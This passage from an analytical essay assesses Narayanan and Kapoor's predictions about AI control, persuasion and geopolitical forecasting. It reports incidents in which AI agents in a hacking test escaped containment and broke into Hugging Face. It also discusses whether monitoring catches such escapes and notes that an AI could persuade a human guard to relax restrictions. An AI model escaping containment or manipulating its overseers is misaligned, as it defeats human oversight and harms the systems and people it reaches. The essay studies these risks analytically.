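Both readings are partly right. The incidents support the idea that faults tend to appear early, and OpenAI's shelved release shows that a company will sometimes give up a product because of them. But the incidents also count against the idea that early settings are minor ones. A test of hacking ability is a minor setting only while the barriers around it hold, which becomes less certain as models get better at hacking.

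The filter could still work if developers strengthen containment and monitoring as fast as their models improve. OpenAI has some evidence that this is possible. It replayed the July attack through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be. In the September incident, which was real, the monitoring worked, but the run apparently went on for two hours.

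### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. These predictions also bear on control, since Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be easier to control if it has no superhuman power to persuade people.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. These opponents were highly trained, and a threefold difference is meaningful. But the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an older experiment, in which an AI system persuaded people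 to give up a £20 bonus to charity. A person who gives £5 to a good cause after a pleasant conversation hasn't clearly acted against her own interests, unlike an engineer who hands over a password that will get her dismissed.

An experiment that tested the prediction as worded would have to lead people into decisions that harm them, which few ethics committees would allow. Another weakness is that almost anything people do voluntarily can be redescribed as something they wanted, so Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say beforehand which acts count as against a person's interests. The donation result is already worrying for human control, because someone guarding an AI system might be talked into relaxing a restriction without feeling that she was acting against her interests.

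Forecasting has clearer scores. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) a score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 on ForecastBench, its test comparing models with people. It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus. Models have improved a lot since then, so AI can now do at least this well.

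Even a tie would not refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets and so expect roughly a tie. To refute it, AI would have to clearly beat trained people, preferably teams with simple tools, specifically on geopolitical questions. ForecastBench mixes these with questions on other topics, such as economic statistics, and many people in an open contest have no special training.

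A clear lead would also be hard to establish. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and one who says 70% has 0.17. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it would take about 250 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's average lead to reach twice its standard error. There are too few major elections to supply that many questions quickly, and their results are often related. If AI becomes somewhat better than the best human teams at forecasting elections, it may take years for anyone to be sure.
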